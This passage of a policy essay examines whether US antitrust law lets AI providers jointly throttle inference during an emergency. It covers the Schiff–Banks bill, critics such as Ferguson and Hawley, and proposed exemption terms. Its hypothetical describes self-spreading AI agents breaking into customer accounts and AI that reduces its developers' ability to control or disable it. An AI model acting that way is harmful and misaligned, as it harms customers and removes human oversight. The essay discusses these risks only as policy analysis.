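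Guidance would give a joint cut much less protection. Under the 2000 guidelines, the agencies normally did not challenge a collaboration if its members together held no more than 20% of the market. That "safety zone" excluded agreements that were illegal per se, and four leading AI providers would probably exceed 20%. New guidelines could be more generous, but they wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

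A review letter would apply to one specific plan, so the Justice Department could examine its triggers and percentages. But the pandemic letters showed that the department is unlikely to clear a joint 60% cap unless a federal agency sets and supervises it.

### What the research act leaves out

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint ventures two main protections. Courts must judge the ventures under the rule of reason, and a venture that has notified the agencies owes only actual damages, rather than triple, for the conduct described in its notice. In the 72-hour example, the second protection would reduce the subscribers' claim from $120 million to $40 million.

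The Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, prototype testing, exchanges of research information and some joint production. It excludes agreements "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" the marketing, distribution or provision of a product or service by the venture's members, with narrow exceptions such as distributing the venture's own products among its members. The same wording excludes agreements about production outside the venture. The definition also excludes agreements to divide markets, and exchanges of information about prices, sales or production that the venture doesn't reasonably need.

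The four providers each sell their own inference, which no joint venture produces. An agreement to serve 40% less therefore restricts the members' "provision" of a service, and the Act doesn't protect it. If the providers set up a joint laboratory to study the harmful agents, the Act could protect that work, but it would not protect a decision made there to cut every provider's service.

Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow output limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The limits might apply only after a specific event, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability.

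To work, this amendment would also need a sentence in which Congress told courts to consider the harm that the capacity limit was meant to prevent. Without that instruction, *Professional Engineers* would prevent a court applying the rule of reason from counting safety benefits. The providers might then still lose, although the cap on damages would reduce what they owed.

### Sharing warnings under the cybersecurity act

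The 2014 statement on cybersecurity didn't fully reassure companies, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. Under the Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they share information about cyber threats or help one another stop them. This exemption also covers state antitrust laws, to the extent that they are consistent with federal ones.

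The Act doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". Suppose the four heads of security hold a call about the agents. If one describes the commands that the agents send and another offers to lend two engineers, the Act should protect both, because the agents are breaking into customers' accounts. If a third announces that their company will reduce output to 60% at one o'clock, the Act probably doesn't protect that, because it is information about future output.

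AI also creates dangers that aren't cyber threats in the ordinary sense, such as a model that helps someone design a biological weapon. Felstead thinks the Act's existing wording might cover some safety research but would prefer an explicit AI clause. Just Security considers the Act too narrow for the current risks and concedes that it may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed. The main benefit was certainty, which company lawyers need when an engineer wants to call a rival within the hour.

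The Act lapsed during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. In February 2026 Congress renewed it only until the end of September, according to the news site Cybersecurity Dive. Providers that want to rely on it for warnings after that date would first have to confirm that Congress has extended it again.

A draft AI bill in the House would keep the Act in force through fiscal 2035. ArcaMax reported that a long-term renewal has stalled partly because some politicians object to the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency.

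### The Schiff–Banks bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Schiff, a Democrat, and Banks, a Republican, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced an AI version of the cybersecurity exemption. They promoted it mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the America First Policy Institute among its supporters.

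The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, would protect companies that exchange information or help one another with listed AI security risks. It would also protect agreements to reduce those risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use" or development of AI. A joint cut in inference limits use, so the bill would cover it if it addressed a listed risk.

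The six risks on the list include serious disruption of critical infrastructure and AI that substantially reduces the ability of its developer or the authorities to control, contain or disable it. Agents spreading through customer accounts faster than engineers can isolate them would probably fit the second description, even if they had not yet disrupted critical infrastructure.

Before starting, the companies would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice of the risk and the planned limit, but they wouldn't have to wait for an answer. In the 72-hour example, the providers could send the notice at 12:45 p.m. and cut capacity at 1:00 p.m. No existing American procedure would protect a joint cut nearly as quickly unless officials had already approved the plan.

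If someone sued, each company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows other purposes only if they account for an insubstantial part of the conduct. A plaintiff would therefore look at prices. If the providers' combined revenue had risen by 56%, as in the earlier example, the companies would struggle to persuade a jury that profit had played almost no role.

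The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a limit that was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. This power would be useful if a joint cut was driving the agents towards providers with weaker monitoring.

The bill has few rules for joint limits. Its ban on price-fixing, market division and boycotts applies only to the clause on exchanging information and assistance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's statement that the bill keeps safeguards against price-fixing "fully intact" is therefore overstated. The drafters may have left joint limits out of the ban because courts treat agreements on output much like price-fixing. The exclusive-purpose test would catch most abuses, but the bill could still forbid the companies to discuss prices.

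The bill also does not require any official to agree that there is an emergency. It does not require the limit to have an end date, and the exemption never expires. The Justice Department could use the notice only when seeking an injunction and would have to keep it from the public. Customers might not learn that a notice existed until a company relied on it in court. The same clause would protect a year-long pause in training as well as a three-day cut in service, so critics of a general slowdown have reason to oppose the whole bill.

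Latta had proposed an earlier version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It would have protected exchanges of information for "coordinating strategies" to reduce the risks, whereas the July bill explicitly covers agreements. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. The separate bill is S. 5105 in the U.S. Senate. Its House counterpart, H.R. 9914, went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists no later action.

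### Moats, monopolies and "how about, stop"

Amodei's public request for a waiver in September drew much more attention to the idea of an exemption, most of it hostile. Three days later, in what he called a personal opinion, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulations can keep new companies out of a market, and an exemption would let the companies already in it coordinate behind that barrier.

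Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar charge to the administration. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from challengers. Ferguson's argument is strongest against a long slowdown combined with licensing rules that only large companies can afford. A three-day cut gives smaller rivals a chance to win customers, as long as nobody forces them to join.

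Senator Josh Hawley objected to the size of the companies. He said there was "no world" in which he would consent to letting three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". The four providers in the throttling example are the kind of group he described.

*Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz's answer to companies that say they are about to destroy the world: "How about, stop." David Sacks made much the same point when he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic in September. OpenAI needed no exemption for its own pauses in 2026, but a company acting alone may not be able to stop a danger that moves between providers.

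In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout attacked the companies' wider push for immunity from collusion law, a regulator of their own and an end to state AI laws, all of which would take them out of the ordinary legal system. Hanley and Rao also oppose an exemption and would instead structure the labs' safety talks carefully until Washington has better leadership. The FAA's private meetings with airlines show that structured talks can achieve a lot without an exemption, but those meetings also depend on an agency that can impose the final cut in service. Without such an agency, structured talks would be more useful for sharing warnings than for reducing service.

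The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. It asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which are closer to a pause than to emergency throttling. Most of those who answered opposed an exemption but saw some value in agency guidance, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). They gave several reasons:

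- Industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition.
- A statute can become outdated as technology changes, while agencies can amend or withdraw guidance.
- Short-term politics could distort whatever Congress wrote.

One panellist preferred regulating AI directly, because the leading developers had shown they wouldn't contain the risks themselves. Another thought a standard-setting body could handle safety under existing law. Several favoured review letters, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies.

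These are good arguments against a broad exemption, but the panel's preferred alternative wouldn't make a joint cut lawful. One panellist warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition. If so, courts might still reject a joint 40% cut that agency guidelines had approved on safety grounds. Congress, unlike the agencies, could change that rule.

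### Terms for a throttling-only exemption

Congress could meet many of these objections with an exemption that covers only emergency cuts in inference. The table below lists example terms, and its last column compares them with the Schiff–Banks bill's rules for joint limits.

| Term | Possible rule | Objection it answers | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Self-spreading agents are active at two or more providers, whose engineers can't isolate them within an hour | A general safety exception would amount to repealing the Sherman Act (*Professional Engineers*) | Six broad risks |
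| Official declaration | A named official confirms the emergency and sets the maximum cut | Powerful companies would "collude together" (Hawley) | Notice to the Justice Department only |
| Time limit | 72 hours, with one extension if officials publish new evidence | Emergency limits tend to outlast the emergency, as at O'Hare airport | None |
| Equal cuts | Every participant cuts the same percentage of its average computing power over the previous week | Officials or large companies could favour particular rivals | None |
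| Prices | Participants freeze prices, don't discuss them, and credit subscribers | Sellers profit from scarcity, like a cartel | No specific ban |
| Records | Participants keep a transcript of every joint call for five years | Safety can be cover for an anticompetitive deal (Chamber panel) | One confidential notice |
| Outsiders' access | Any provider may join or stay out; state attorneys general and an independent reviewer can see the records | Incumbents would protect themselves from challengers (Ferguson) and escape ordinary law (Teachout) | Open to any company, but no outside access to records |
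| Expiry | The exemption ends after three years unless Congress renews it | Technology makes statutes obsolete (Chamber panel) | None |

The price freeze matters most because it stops providers from profiting from scarcity. In the earlier example, selling 48 units at the frozen price of 20 brings in 960, so the providers' combined revenue falls by 40% instead of rising. They would therefore have little reason to exaggerate an emergency. Subscribers would recover their losses without suing, and in exchange the providers would no longer risk treble damages.

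The official declaration is harder to get right, because the official might be asleep or unwilling to decide. One solution is to let the providers start limiting service as soon as they send a notice, but to end their protection after six hours unless the official has confirmed the emergency. Six hours at 60% of normal service would cost someone on a $20 monthly plan about seven cents. If the official said no, the providers would have to restore service, but nobody could sue them over those six hours. Hawley would probably dislike letting the companies act together without government approval for even that long.

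Equal percentage cuts are easy to check but can be unfair to a provider with few infected accounts. The exemption could let a provider return to full service once an independent reviewer confirmed that its engineers had isolated the agents. At the frozen price, that provider's revenue would rise from 240 back to 400 while its rivals were still waiting. All four would therefore have a strong incentive to clean up their systems quickly, but also some incentive to claim success too early, so the reviewer would need direct access to their data.

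Letting providers stay out of the agreement answers Ferguson's concern about new competitors, but the agents could move to those providers. The exemption could require participants to send the agents' fingerprints to non-participants at the same time as they send them to each other. A small provider could then block the agents without cutting its service, but the exemption would not require it to.

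An exemption this narrow wouldn't let the labs agree to develop AI more slowly, so it wouldn't give Amodei what he asked for in September. That might make it easier to pass, because lawmakers who see the slowdown as a ploy by the leading labs could still vote for a three-day emergency measure.
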